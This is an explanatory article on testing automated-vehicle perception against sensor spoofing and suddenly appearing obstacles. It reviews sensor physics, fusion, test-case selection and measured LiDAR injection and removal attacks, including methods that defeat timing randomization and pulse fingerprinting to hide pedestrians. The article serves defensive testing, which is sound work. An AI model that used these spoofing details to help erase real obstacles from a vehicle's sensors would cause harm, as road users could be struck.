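# Testing automated vehicle perception against sensor spoofing and suddenly appearing obstacles

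## Background: how an automated vehicle sees, and how it can be caught out

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without continuous human control. Its perception component turns sensor data into a list of the objects around the vehicle, with their positions and speeds, which the system uses to brake and steer. The list can be wrong because of sensor spoofing, in which someone deliberately uses signals or objects in a sensor's surroundings to make it produce false data. The list can also lack an object without any interference, for example when a child who was hidden from every sensor by a parked van has just stepped into the road. Engineers test automated vehicles against both cases, on recorded data, in simulators and on test tracks. They call the vehicle under test the ego vehicle.

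### What the three sensors measure

Automated vehicles typically have at least cameras, radar and LiDAR (light detection and ranging), according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021).

A camera measures the light that arrives from each direction. A neural network then draws a rectangle around each object it recognises and attaches a label and a confidence score. The image has enough detail to distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian, but it contains no depth. A small object nearby and a large one far away can fill the same pixels, so the software has to estimate distance from geometry, for instance from the shift between the views of two lenses. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, list the lack of depth among the camera's limits, along with its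 sensitivity to lighting and weather.

LiDAR gets distance directly. It sends out a laser pulse and times the echo:

distance = speed of light × delay / 2

The division by two is there because the light travels out and back. Light covers about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so the echo from a van 30 m away returns after roughly 200 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the van by 15 cm. The sensor repeats the measurement direction by direction across its field of view, as *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (2025) describes, and each echo becomes one point with three coordinates. Together the points make up a point cloud, in which software looks for clusters shaped like cars or people. (Some LiDARs measure a frequency shift in the returning light instead of timing a pulse.)

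The formula uses only a delay and a direction, not the source of the light, so a pulse from another source can produce a point just as an echo does if it arrives at a plausible moment. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on perception, likewise attributes LiDAR's exposure to phantom points to its being an active sensor.

Radar sends out radio waves, usually at 77 to 79 GHz. In the common design, the transmitted frequency rises steadily, so an echo returns at a lower frequency than the signal being sent at that moment, and the difference grows with distance. Motion adds a Doppler shift, which lets radar measure relative speed directly, whereas a camera or a pulsed LiDAR has to compare successive frames. Radar also works in fog and darkness, but its angular resolution is coarse, and how well it detects an object depends heavily on the object's material. *AD²*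 (2026) notes that metal strengthens the radar return while wood is virtually transparent. Radar therefore detects a delivery van much more easily than a wooden pallet that has fallen off it.

### From detection to braking

In the earlier example of the child behind the van, the first camera frames show only her head and a shoulder past the bumper, so the detector may return a box with a low confidence score or no box at all. A few LiDAR points land on her at about the same time.

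Sensor fusion combines camera and LiDAR data. In early fusion, the software projects the LiDAR points onto the camera image and works on the joint data, which requires precise calibration and a lot of computing. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software pairs a camera box with a LiDAR box if they overlap by more than a set fraction of their combined area. Late fusion is more modular, but its designers must decide in advance what the software does when only one detector returns a box. If it accepts that box, a single false signal can make it report an object that isn't there, but if it requires both detectors to agree, one blinded sensor can make it miss a real child. Khan and colleagues conclude that the fusion logic becomes a new point of failure, since an attacker can target the rule that reconciles the sensors.

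Tracking then links detections from successive frames into one object with a path and a speed. A track usually survives a frame or two without a detection, and many trackers require several detections before they treat an object as real, which causes a confirmation delay. Prediction extends the track over the next few seconds. Planning compares the child's predicted path with the vehicle's own and selects braking, and control turns that decision into brake commands. Each module treats the previous module's output as correct, so an early error can carry through to the brake commands.

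An error can also change as it passes from one module to the next. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers, follows sensor attacks through all of these modules. One of its examples is a false lead vehicle, a car ahead that exists only in the LiDAR data. Hard braking requires a conflict close in front of the ego vehicle, and false objects nearer than 5 m remain difficult to produce against modern sensors and robust detectors. According to the survey, a moving false object at medium range can still lead to hard braking, because the prediction module extrapolates its track into a conflict nearby. Every such attack also depends on fusion, where the error ends unless the false data outweigh the data from the other sensors.

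### Ghosts, missed obstacles and edge cases

A ghost obstacle, or false positive, is an obstacle that perception reports but that does not exist. A false negative is a real obstacle that perception fails to report. Spoofing can cause either error. Injection makes a nonexistent obstacle appear in the sensor data, and removal makes a real one disappear. Both errors can also occur without an attacker. Radar waves that bounce off several surfaces before returning produce ghost targets on ordinary roads, and fog or a weakening laser can reduce the number of returns from a real car.

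This yes-or-no scheme doesn't capture late detection well. If the detector first reports the child 0.4 seconds after she comes into view, a count over the whole recording shows an object found, with a few missed frames at the beginning. Missing those frames may determine whether the car hits her. A test of sudden obstacles therefore needs to measure detection delay as well as count detections. The delay is measured from exposure, the moment at which a hidden obstacle first becomes visible to the ego vehicle.

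"Fault" is a misleading word for much of this. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, deals with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, but in the van example the sensors work and the child was simply out of view. Hazards that arise when a system works as designed but that is not enough are covered by ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality.

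Spoofed sensors and sudden obstacles both count as edge cases, which are rare or extreme situations near or beyond the limits of what engineers designed and tested the system for. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, found no unified definition of the term and no agreed threshold for "rare". They define an edge case as a novel or rare situation that needs specific design attention and will occur often enough in a full-scale fleet to be a problem. They include "novel" to cover cases such as the e-scooter, which was new to the streets but did not stay rare for long. A strange object far from the drivable area is an anomaly but not an edge case, because it does not affect the driving.

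Some researchers reserve "edge case" for one parameter at an extreme value, such as very low visibility, and use "corner case" for an awkward combination of ordinary values. The child is a corner case under these definitions, because a parked van, a pedestrian and a car at the speed limit are all ordinary. Most of the literature uses the two terms interchangeably.

### Testing one part and testing the whole vehicle

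A component-level test examines one part alone, most often the object detector on recorded data. A system-level test covers the whole driving system and judges it by what the vehicle does, such as whether it braked or hit anything. Hoss and colleagues point out a practical advantage of recorded data, which is that testers can run many perception algorithms on the same recording. But a recording is open loop, meaning that the next frame stays the same whatever the detector reports. In a closed loop, the vehicle's actions change what its sensors pick up next, so a car that slows down early approaches the van more slowly and has more frames in which to detect the child.

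*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes a closed-loop test of this kind. The researchers fed manipulated images to three agents driving in the CARLA simulator and measured, among other things, how much of the route each agent completed and how often it strayed from its lane.

Component-level and system-level results can differ widely. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which attacks that caused misdetection rates above 70% at component level could still have no system-level effect when the test included tracking, planning and control. Suppose a detector runs at ten frames a second and misses an object in 70% of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the object for a whole second would be 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%. The true figure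 would be higher, because misses under attack are unlikely to be independent when the same disturbance is present frame after frame, and because a single detection may not be enough to open a track. Still, a per-frame miss rate is not a collision rate. Even a detector that misses only 4 frames in 100 can do great harm if those are the first four after the obstacle becomes visible.

### How much warning a car needs

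Suppose that a stationary obstacle appears in the path of a car travelling at speed v, at a distance d. If the car did not react, it would hit the obstacle after a time d/v. This is the reaction window, T. A total delay t passes between exposure and the start of braking, and it includes every step of the chain from sensor to brakes. The car covers a distance v × t during the delay and then needs v²/(2a) to stop at a constant deceleration a. It stops in time only if

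d ≥ v × t + v²/(2a)

and dividing both sides by v gives the condition in terms of time:

T ≥ t + v/(2a)

The formula is standard. Alms, Couéraud and Wagner (2024), in *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO*, give the safe gap behind a moving vehicle, which reduces to the distance condition when that vehicle is stationary. Elli and Weast (2021), in *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements*, arrive at the same expression for the time an oncoming car needs if somebody turns across its path.

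At 50 km/h, which is 13.9 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the threshold is 0.5 + 0.87, or about 1.37 seconds. The obstacle has to come into view at least 19 m ahead. If the window is only 1.0 second, the car uses up half of its 13.9 m before the brakes act. The impact speed follows from

impact speed² = v² − 2a × v × (T − t)

which gives about 33 km/h. (If the window is shorter than the delay, the car hits the obstacle at full speed.) Another tenth of a second of delay would raise the impact speed to about 37 km/h.

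Those inputs are fairly favourable to the car. The safety model in UN Regulation No. 157, the international rules for automated lane keeping, assumes a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and a maximum deceleration of 6 m/s² (*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). In the same formula, these values raise the threshold at 50 km/h to about 1.9 seconds.

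| Reaction window | Impact speed with 0.5 s delay and 8 m/s² | Impact speed with 0.75 s delay and 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 50 km/h | 50 km/h |
| 1.0 s | 33 km/h | 44 km/h |
| 1.2 s | 22 km/h | 39 km/h |
| 1.5 s | no impact | 30 km/h |
| 2.0 s | no impact | no impact |

The derivation makes several simplifications, some of which overstate the car's ability to avoid a collision and some of which understate it. Assuming constant deceleration overstates how quickly the car can stop, because real brakes take time to build up force. The UN model limits that build-up to 12.65 m/s³, which adds nearly a quarter of a second to its threshold. The formula also leaves out steering, so it counts some collisions as unavoidable when a swerve would prevent them. Finally, it assumes that the obstacle stays in the path. A child who keeps running may get clear before the car arrives, and even late braking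 gives her more time to do so.

Braking for an obstacle that does not exist can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² from 50 km/h, and a driver behind it at the same speed takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The safe-distance formula that Elli and Weast use, without its allowance for acceleration during the response time, gives a required gap of about 18 m, or 1.3 seconds at that speed. A driver who follows more closely will hit the ego vehicle unless he brakes harder or steers away.

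### Accident and intent

Testers can in principle use fleet records or accident data to estimate how often per million kilometres a child steps out from behind a van on a given kind of road, and how much warning the driver usually had. The definition that Rahmani and colleagues adopt depends on a frequency of this kind. Knowing the frequency lets a tester give more weight to more common cases. Spoofing has no natural frequency to measure, because an attacker chooses when and where to do it. Zhang and colleagues describe an injected error by properties that include how precisely the attacker controls it, how many frames it lasts and how far it exceeds an ordinary disturbance. Equipment and physics limit all of these, often severely. Within those limits, though, an attacker may first try a combination of circumstances so unusual that a tester of sudden obstacles would sensibly leave it until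 last.

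## How the test cases are chosen

Testers can find many sudden-obstacle cases in records of past events on the road, but for spoofing they have to start with what an attacker could do. Industry standards divide the work the same way.

### What the standards cover

ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles. Engineers who follow it begin their threat analysis with something worth protecting, such as the integrity of the LiDAR data, and work out how someone could corrupt it and what harm would follow. They rate the impact from negligible to severe and the feasibility of the attack from very low to high. One accepted way to rate feasibility is to score the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attacker would need. Impact and feasibility together give a risk value, and the threats with the highest values are the obvious ones to test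 first.

Engineers who follow ISO 21448, published in 2022, look for triggering conditions, which are features of a scene that cause a hazardous reaction in a system that works as designed. Examples include a parked van that hides a child and low sun behind a pedestrian. Rahmani and colleagues call edge cases prime examples of triggering conditions. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats.

ISO 34502, also from 2022, is a framework for evaluating safety with scenarios. It sorts the causes of critical situations into traffic disturbances (another car cuts in), perception disturbances (a sensor misjudges something or has its view blocked) and vehicle control disturbances (a gust of wind or a slippery road). The child behind the van would be a perception disturbance, but the framework covers only motorways and similar limited-access roads. It also leaves out cybersecurity, so a ghost car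 caused by a radar reflection counts as a perception disturbance, while an identical one created by an attacker's transmitter falls under ISO/SAE 21434.

### From a threat to a chain of errors

A threat analysis typically produces a statement such as "an attacker makes a nonexistent vehicle appear in the LiDAR data". Nobody can run that as a test, because it has no distance, speed or duration, and it leaves open whether the car would react at all. Zhang and colleagues address the last point with their System Error Propagation Graph. They drew one for each attack paper in their survey. Its nodes are attacks, errors inside the driving system and physical consequences such as braking or a collision, and each link between nodes carries a condition that the error must meet to get through. Six attributes describe a node:

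| Attribute | What it records |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the attacker controls the error |
| Continuity | Whether the error appears in one frame, in several or reliably in every frame |
| Intensity | How far the error exceeds an ordinary fault |
| Dynamic target | Whether the ego vehicle is moving |
| Dynamic impact | Whether the error changes over time |
| Distance from impact to target | How near to the ego vehicle the error takes effect |

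An error inherits its attributes from the one before it unless a rule changes them. For example, if an attack succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames, its continuity cannot rate higher than medium. A 90% success rate means about one failed frame per second at ten frames a second, which many trackers can bridge, but two at twenty frames a second, so the threshold is best treated as a rule of thumb.

Tracking raises continuity from medium to high, and prediction can shorten the distance from medium to close. An error needs at least medium continuity to corrupt tracking and high continuity to corrupt prediction, and in both cases it must also change over time. (The paper prints this rule once with an equals sign and once with a greater-than sign. "At least" is the reading that makes sense, since no level ranks above high.) Braking and collisions require a close distance and a moving ego vehicle.

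If the false lead vehicle described earlier appears at medium distance in 80% of frames, it has medium continuity. When the detection goes straight to the planner, the distance stays medium, so the condition for braking is not met. If the false vehicle is moving, however, it can enter tracking, which raises its continuity to high. High continuity is enough to corrupt prediction, which can then shorten the distance to close. This meets the condition for braking if the false vehicle also survives fusion.

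The direct route may deserve a higher rating than it has in the graph. A ghost is "close" if it is near enough to trigger an immediate response, and that distance depends on the car's speed. Ghosts nearer than 5 m are hard to produce because a real car at that range returns a dense cloud of points, but a car at 50 km/h needs about 19 m to stop even under the favourable assumptions used earlier. A stationary ghost at 15 m would require full braking without relying on prediction, so a test set should include one.

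Fifteen security researchers reviewed graphs of papers that they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated each aspect of the graphs correct or largely correct, but only 53% were satisfied with the treatment of uncertainty. The graphs are particularly weak on sensor fusion, because researchers had evaluated only 4 of the survey's 59 attacks on object detection or localisation with fusion in place. For most attacks, the fusion condition therefore rests on expert judgement. The method also applies only to systems with separate modules for perception, tracking, prediction and planning, not to those in which one neural network performs all four tasks.

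The graph is good for finding routes that nobody has tried. Zhang and colleagues list twelve, including delaying one sensor's data relative to another's. They tested this delay on recorded drives with BEVFusion, a detector that combines camera and LiDAR data. When the LiDAR data was one second late, the detector missed a vehicle 10 m ahead. Earlier researchers studying misaligned sensors had typically assumed delays below half a second.

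### The false lead vehicle as a test specification

An engineer has to replace each attribute with a number to turn the graph into a test. The values below are illustrative, and whether each is realistic would depend on the measured limits of spoofing.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Ego vehicle | 50 km/h on a straight road, clear weather |
| Injected object | A car-sized object in the LiDAR data only |
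| Starting position | 20 m ahead, same lane, same speed |
| Motion | Constant speed for 1 s, then slowing at 4 m/s² for 2 s, then gone |
| Share of frames containing the ghost | 95%, 80% and 60%, with missed frames scattered in some runs and consecutive in others |
| Road | With and without clear lane markings |
| Comparison runs | No ghost; a stationary ghost at 15 m; a real car with the same motion while low sun dazzles the camera |
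| Measurements | Whether a track opens, the predicted path, the ego vehicle's peak deceleration |
| Failure in the ghost runs | Peak deceleration more than 3 m/s² above the run without a ghost |

If the ego vehicle holds its speed, the gap shrinks from 20 m to 12 m, so the ghost never comes within the difficult 5 m. Whether the car brakes hard depends on its prediction module. One second after the ghost starts to slow, the gap is 18 m and the ghost's speed is 9.9 m/s. If the module predicts that the ghost will hold this speed, the car can avoid reaching it by decelerating at about 0.5 m/s² after a half-second delay. If the module instead predicts that the ghost will brake to a standstill, the car has about 23 m left to stop and needs about 4.1 m/s². The detector's output is the same in both cases, so testing the detector alone can't distinguish them.

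The frame shares lie on both sides of the 90% threshold so that the tester can check whether tracking makes up for the missing frames. The lane markings matter because, as Zhang and colleagues report, Baidu's open-source driving software Apollo uses its neural predictor only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, it relies mainly on the lanes. Apollo may also skip prediction for objects that move too slowly, so a ghost that starts at walking pace might not test prediction at all. The run with the dazzled camera is there to detect a car that ignores every object that appears only in the LiDAR data. Such a car would do well against the ghosts but would drive into the real car.

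### Hazard analysis and expert catalogues

For sudden obstacles, the analysis starts from the vehicle's task and its known limits. In system-theoretic process analysis, one established method, engineers take each control action and consider when giving it, omitting it or mistiming it would be dangerous. For the child behind the van, the danger is braking too late. The van may block the sensors' view, the detector may give a half-visible child a low score, or the tracker may wait for more detections. Each cause suggests something to vary in a test, such as the position of the van, the visible part of the child or her speed. Rahmani and colleagues add that engineers can also use failure logs from earlier vehicle generations in the analysis.

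Hazard analysis depends on what its participants know about the system. Expert catalogues draw on a wider range of material, including traffic rules, crash causes and the behaviour of other road users. Rahmani and colleagues describe three steps. Experts collect the factors that make a situation critical, then describe them in an ontology, a fixed vocabulary of things and relations that a computer can search. Finally, they choose which combinations to test, based on how often each would occur and how severe the result would be. One example in their survey combines a planned path that crosses another road user's with an obstructed view and a right-of-way violation. Experts can also include values beyond those measured. If lead vehicles in recorded drives brake at up to 4.6 m/s², a catalogue might include braking at up to 6 m/s².

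It is easy to combine conditions in ways that make no physical sense. Rahmani and colleagues warn of such "imaginary edge cases" and recommend checking proposed cases against real-world data. One of their own examples comes close to being imaginary. It combines rain of at least 20 mm an hour, a curve with a radius of at most 100 m and a speed of at least 100 km/h, with a vehicle further ahead braking. A car at 100 km/h on a 100 m radius needs a sideways acceleration of 7.7 m/s², more than ordinary tyres usually manage on a soaked road. The car would probably leave the road before it had to respond to the braking vehicle.

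A catalogue can also omit things its contributors have never encountered. An expert who listed road users before e-scooters appeared would have had little reason to include them, even though they were predictable in principle.

### Crash and near-miss records

Unlike a catalogue, a crash database provides evidence that a case really occurs. Test designers reduce a set of coded crash reports to a short list of typical conflicts with speeds and collision points, usually picked for their frequency and severity. This process loses much of the information in the reports. According to Rahmani and colleagues, test designers have to simplify a crash until they can stage it physically, and the codes of one database may not match the vocabulary of another. Selecting by frequency also makes edge cases less likely to be chosen. To find them, a tester would set a minimum frequency and look for cases just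 above it.

Rahmani and colleagues describe how Moradloo and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to pick out edge cases from crashes reported to the US road safety agency. These edge cases often involved an uncommon obstacle or another road user who broke the law.

Most crash records describe the failures of human drivers, such as looking at a phone. A tester learns little from them about a system that never looks away but may mistake a half-hidden child for part of a van. Records of automated vehicles are more relevant but much scarcer. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) cites 415 reported incidents involving the cars of the robotaxi company Waymo between June 2021 and June 2024. It notes that many were collisions in which a human driver hit the Waymo car, for instance from behind. A report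 of a rear-end collision may not show whether the car in front had braked for an obstacle that wasn't there.

Test cases also come from near misses in driving data. One way to find these is to calculate the brake threat number, which is the deceleration needed to avoid a collision divided by the maximum the car can achieve. If a child appears 25 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h and braking starts after half a second, the car must brake at 5.3 m/s² to stop in time. If it can achieve 8 m/s², the brake threat number is 0.67. Åsljung and colleagues, again cited by Rahmani and colleagues, preferred this measure to time-to-collision because it fluctuates less from moment to moment. But if the car never detected the child, the child is missing from its object list, and the near miss can be found only by re-examining the raw sensor data.

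### Automated search

Testers use search to look for cases that have not been recorded. Shimanuki and colleagues reviewed 110 studies, 87 of which identify or generate corner cases, and found that identification methods usually combine a search algorithm with a simulator.

*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes SimsV, a tool that chooses test cases by repeatedly mutating simulated scenes. Pham, Yang and Yang tested Apollo 7.0 with it, a version released in December 2021, so the failures they found are in old software. SimsV starts with a queue of ten scenes, each with one random obstacle near the ego vehicle. It takes a scene from the queue and mutates it by adding or removing an obstacle, swapping two, moving one by a metre, changing its speed or turning it by 90 degrees. The simulator runs the new scene for five seconds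 with Apollo driving, and SimsV scores the run. If the new scene scores better than its parent, it replaces the parent in the queue. Otherwise the parent goes back into the queue for another random mutation.

Pham and colleagues compared two scores for choosing test scenes. One counts the neurons in Apollo's detection networks that a new scene activates but its parent scene did not, on the theory that unused parts of a network may hide errors. The other counts the obstacles Apollo failed to detect, averaged over the run. With the same software and mutations, the neuron score led to scenes with most of the obstacles on the car's left, while the score for undetected obstacles led to scenes with obstacles all around the car. The choice of score would therefore affect where an engineer looks for faults.

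The main weakness of search is that it drifts towards whatever raises the score most easily. If the score is the number of undetected obstacles, a missed pedestrian behind the car counts as much as one in its lane, and the search can easily raise the score by adding more obstacles. Once the search has found one weakness, small variations on it can fill the queue, so the search never pursues a rarer failure that first requires two or three changes that don't raise the score.

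From 1,200 runs, Pham and colleagues selected promising ones, continued them for up to 45 seconds and found 11 with adverse outcomes, eight of them collisions. These numbers don't give a failure rate, because the search targeted dangerous situations and the researchers then selected from its results. In one case, Apollo detected a pedestrian in only 45% of frames over the four seconds before the crash. Detection became reliable about half a second before impact, too late to stop. In another, the car turned left into a deer it had never detected, though it avoided a pedestrian of normal height in the same place.

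None of the six mutations is designed to hide one obstacle behind another or make it move when the car approaches, so the case of the child behind the van could arise only by chance. A tester could add such mutations and use impact speed as the score, but the search would soon place the child 3 m in front of the bumper, where no car could stop. Pham and colleagues mention that Calò and colleagues searched specifically for avoidable collisions. The reaction window offers a simple way to select such cases. At 50 km/h, with the favourable values used earlier, braking can prevent the collision only if the window is at least 1.37 seconds. Cases with shorter windows are still worth testing, but in a separate group scored by how much speed the car loses before impact.

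Importance sampling reduces the bias in another way. The tester draws dangerous values more often than they occur in traffic, then gives their results proportionally less weight. The estimate then applies to real traffic, provided that the tester knows the natural frequencies and has sampled every dangerous region.

Computing time limits how many test cases can be run. In the SimsV experiments, 300 runs took eight hours and covered 25 minutes of simulated driving, partly because the simulator had to run at a fifth of normal speed to record neuron activity.

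### Should spoofing and natural events share a test set?

Rahmani and colleagues treat edge cases caused by attacks as a "complementary but distinct" field, since many attacks are engineered manipulations rather than rare events. There is also a statistical reason to separate them from natural cases. Importance sampling depends on how often a case occurs naturally, and spoofing has no natural frequency. Suppose a car fails 2 of 1,000 natural cases and 20 of 50 spoofing cases. The pooled failure rate is 2.1%, but it doesn't describe how the car performs in ordinary traffic or under attack, and the tester could halve it by adding another thousand easy natural cases. Unlike a list of cases with hidden children, a list of spoofing cases also becomes outdated as manufacturers fix weaknesses and attackers look for others.

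One reason to use a shared set of test cases for spoofing and suddenly appearing obstacles is that the car handles both with the same tracker and thresholds. A team that tests only against fake obstacles can improve its results by making the tracker wait for more detections, but its tests won't show that the car then reacts later to a real child who suddenly appears. The software also often can't distinguish between the causes of an error. Zhang and colleagues define a low-intensity error as one that is unnoticeable or indistinguishable from an ordinary fault, and Rahmani and colleagues accept that spoofed signals can produce perception errors that amount to edge cases. Some cases also wouldn't fit neatly into either of two separate sets, such as a delayed LiDAR signal at the moment when a pedestrian steps out.

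The statistical objection justifies separate selection, weighting and reporting for the two sets of cases, but not running them on different software versions or with different settings. It is better to require one unchanged configuration to pass both sets, with the mixed cases added to each.

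## What sensor spoofing has been measured to do

The false lead vehicle in the specification above appears in up to 95% of LiDAR frames, starting 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Researchers have drawn cars, people and lettering into the data of one older LiDAR, but they could not do the same with eight other models. Realistic test values therefore have to come from measurements on the vehicle's type of sensor, at speeds and distances close to those of the test.

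### Early LiDAR results and the sensor behind them

For years, studies of LiDAR spoofing focused on the Velodyne VLP-16, a first-generation spinning sensor that fires its lasers in a predictable sequence. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) traces how the attacks developed. In 2015, researchers injected false points by sending the sensor's own pulses back to it. Because these pulses always arrived late, the points could only appear farther away than the spoofing device and in the same direction. From 2017, researchers predicted when the sensor would fire next, which removed both restrictions. They injected about 10 false points at first and about 200 a few years later. Later papers assumed that an attacker could arrange those 200 points in any pattern, although nobody had shown that degree of control.

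Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023), in *You Can’t See Me*, used the VLP-16 to study removal. By default, the sensor keeps only the strongest echo in each direction, and the software discards points that are implausibly close to the sensor. A strong false echo at very short range therefore replaces the real one, and then the software throws it away, leaving a gap where the pedestrian was. The gap could be up to 45° wide. At distance d, an angle θ hides an object of width

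w = 2d × sin(θ/2)

which at 10 m and 45° comes to 7.7 m, or about two lanes.

Cao and colleagues report using a spoofing device to remove an obstacle's points from LiDAR data outdoors, at up to 10 m from the device. With a car moving at 5 km/h, the attack had a 92.7% success rate in removing 90% of the points. When they modelled the attack on three detectors that combine camera and LiDAR data, detection rates fell by 43% to 76%. The collisions they report, with a pedestrian at a crossing and with a stopping vehicle, happened only in simulation, under ideal conditions for the attacker.

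Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues then measured nine LiDARs, old and new, and used the results to model attacks on three main types of object detector trained on five datasets. Injecting a chosen pattern was feasible only on the VLP-16, where better equipment raised the number of false points to more than 6,000. With that many points, an attacker could make an object appear close in front of the car without exploiting a weakness in the detector, which earlier papers had assumed was necessary. Removal attacks that depend on predicting the sensor's firing, including the method of Cao and colleagues, did not work on the newer sensors. A detector design that was robust when trained on one dataset could be vulnerable when trained on another.

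A removal method that needs no knowledge of the firing sequence still worked on many of the newer sensors, although researchers had expected the sensors' protective features to prevent most spoofing. The method could remove more than 5,000 points from a 10 m by 10 m area, enough to hide five cars.

### Why newer LiDARs resist injection better than removal

A LiDAR with timing randomization fires each pulse slightly earlier or later than a fixed schedule would. The sensor times each echo from the actual firing, so its own measurements remain correct. An attacker has to guess the firing time, and an error of 100 nanoseconds moves a false point by 15 m. The points on the back of a real car lie within perhaps 30 cm of each other in depth, so faking them would require timing accurate to about 2 nanoseconds. If the random errors are much larger than that, the fake car becomes a scatter of points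 along the line of sight.

An attacker can erase a real object with scattered false points, because the sensor only has to record something other than the real echo. It doesn't matter whether a false point lands at 8 m or 80 m. Timing randomization therefore stops attackers from creating a convincing fake object but does much less to stop them from erasing a real one.

Pulse fingerprinting makes removal harder as well. The sensor appears to send pulses in pairs, varies the gap between them and accepts an echo only if its gap matches. To create a false object, an attacker must get many points past this check at the right moment. For removal, a false pulse that matches by chance can be enough, but such matches are rare unless the attack is adapted to the sensor. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) found that the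 earlier removal method erased at most about 20% of the points on two fingerprinting sensors, the Hesai AT128 and XT32. Their adapted version erased 100% on the AT128 and 96% on the XT32, in a sector 20° wide and 16° high.

Removal becomes less complete as the sector widens, falling to 90% on the AT128 and 38% on the XT32 at 60°. By the width formula, a 20° sector covers 3.5 m at a distance of 10 m but 1.7 m at 5 m, slightly less than the width of an ordinary car. A simulated attack that hides an entire car right up to the bumper would therefore need a sector wider than 20°. The effect can still last at moderate distances. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues hid a car 12 m from an XT32 outdoors, with a 98% success rate over 15 seconds.

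Manufacturers added both features mainly to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other, and their strength varies. The older removal method fully erased points within a similar sector on the Livox Mid-360, even though that sensor also has fingerprinting. A more elaborate fingerprint would need more pulses, and doubling the pulses doubles the average laser power, which is limited for eye safety. A test report should therefore name the sensor model, not just say that the LiDAR has fingerprinting.

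(An attacker doesn't always need a laser, either. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) models phantom objects caused by mirrors.)

### LiDAR attacks at 60 km/h

Before the 2025 study by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, attacks on approaching vehicles had been demonstrated only at speeds up to 5 km/h and distances of about 10 m. They tested speeds from 10 to 60 km/h on a private road, with the spoofing device up to 110 m from the car. A human drove the car, which had a LiDAR on its roof. A pedestrian stood 2 m to the side of the lane, 10 m from the spoofing device. The researchers made four runs at each speed, grouped the measurements by distance to the pedestrian and counted how often the object detector missed the pedestrian. They began counting at 70 m, where the car had reached its test speed.

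Their main result is a success rate of at least 96% at 60 km/h until the car was 20 m from the pedestrian. It comes from the Livox Horizon, a newer sensor, and the older removal method. They also tested the adapted method on the AT128. The paper gives detection rates without an attack too, which makes it possible to compare misses with and without spoofing:

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: missed under attack at 60 km/h | Horizon: missed without attack | AT128: missed under attack at 60 km/h | AT128: missed without attack |
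|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

Spoofing had a large effect on the Horizon. Between 20 and 30 m, the detector never missed the pedestrian without an attack and almost always missed him with one, which is hard to explain in any other way. For the AT128, the attack's 50% "success" rate at 20 to 30 m is no better than the 51% miss rate without an attack. In the last 10 m, the detector did better under attack than without it, so the success rate there doesn't measure the effect of spoofing. The paper attributes the drop near 20 m to the spoofing equipment failing to pick up some of the sensor's scans. That may be right, but it is hard to tell with a detector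 that misses about half its targets without an attack.

The sample is also small. A car at 60 km/h covers 10 m in 0.6 seconds. If the sensor delivers ten frames a second, four runs give about 24 frames per distance band, and 96% would mean the detector found the pedestrian in one of them. Speed made no clear difference in either set of runs, which is some evidence that the high-speed figures aren't due to chance.

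The 20 m braking distance comes from a Queensland government table and leaves out the reaction distance. Half a second of delay adds 8.3 m at this speed, so an automated car would have to detect the pedestrian from about 28 m away to stop in time. A removal attack could therefore cause a collision even if it stopped working well before the car came within 20 m of the pedestrian. On the AT128, the measurable effect ends at around 30 m, close to the last point at which the car could detect the pedestrian and still stop in time.

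Sato, Suzuki and colleagues estimate that the attack had to remove at least 95% of the pedestrian's points to fool the detector completely. Cao and colleagues counted 90% removal as a success, which by that estimate might not have been enough to hide a pedestrian, although the two studies used different detectors and sensors.

For injection at 60 km/h, the team had to use an older sensor with a predictable firing sequence, the Velodyne VLP-32c. They injected a wall at a fixed place on the road and counted its points:

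| Distance to false wall | Average number of points | Angle covered | Approximate width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 248 | 3.1° | 3.0 m |
| 20–30 m | 1,016 | 10.4° | 4.5 m |
| 0–10 m | 410 | 4.7° | 0.4 m |

The formula above gives these widths if the angles are horizontal and the wall is in the middle of each band. A real wall takes up more of the view as the car approaches, but the spoofed one shrank to a strip, so a simulated ghost that keeps its size until the car reaches it is more convincing than the one measured here. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues infer that a car would have to brake hard for the wall, because the wall had more than 1,000 points at about the braking distance. They counted points in these runs but did not test whether driving software would brake. The wall was also stationary, so the measurements offer only indirect support for a test in which a false lead vehicle slows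 down.

### Trials with the driving software in control

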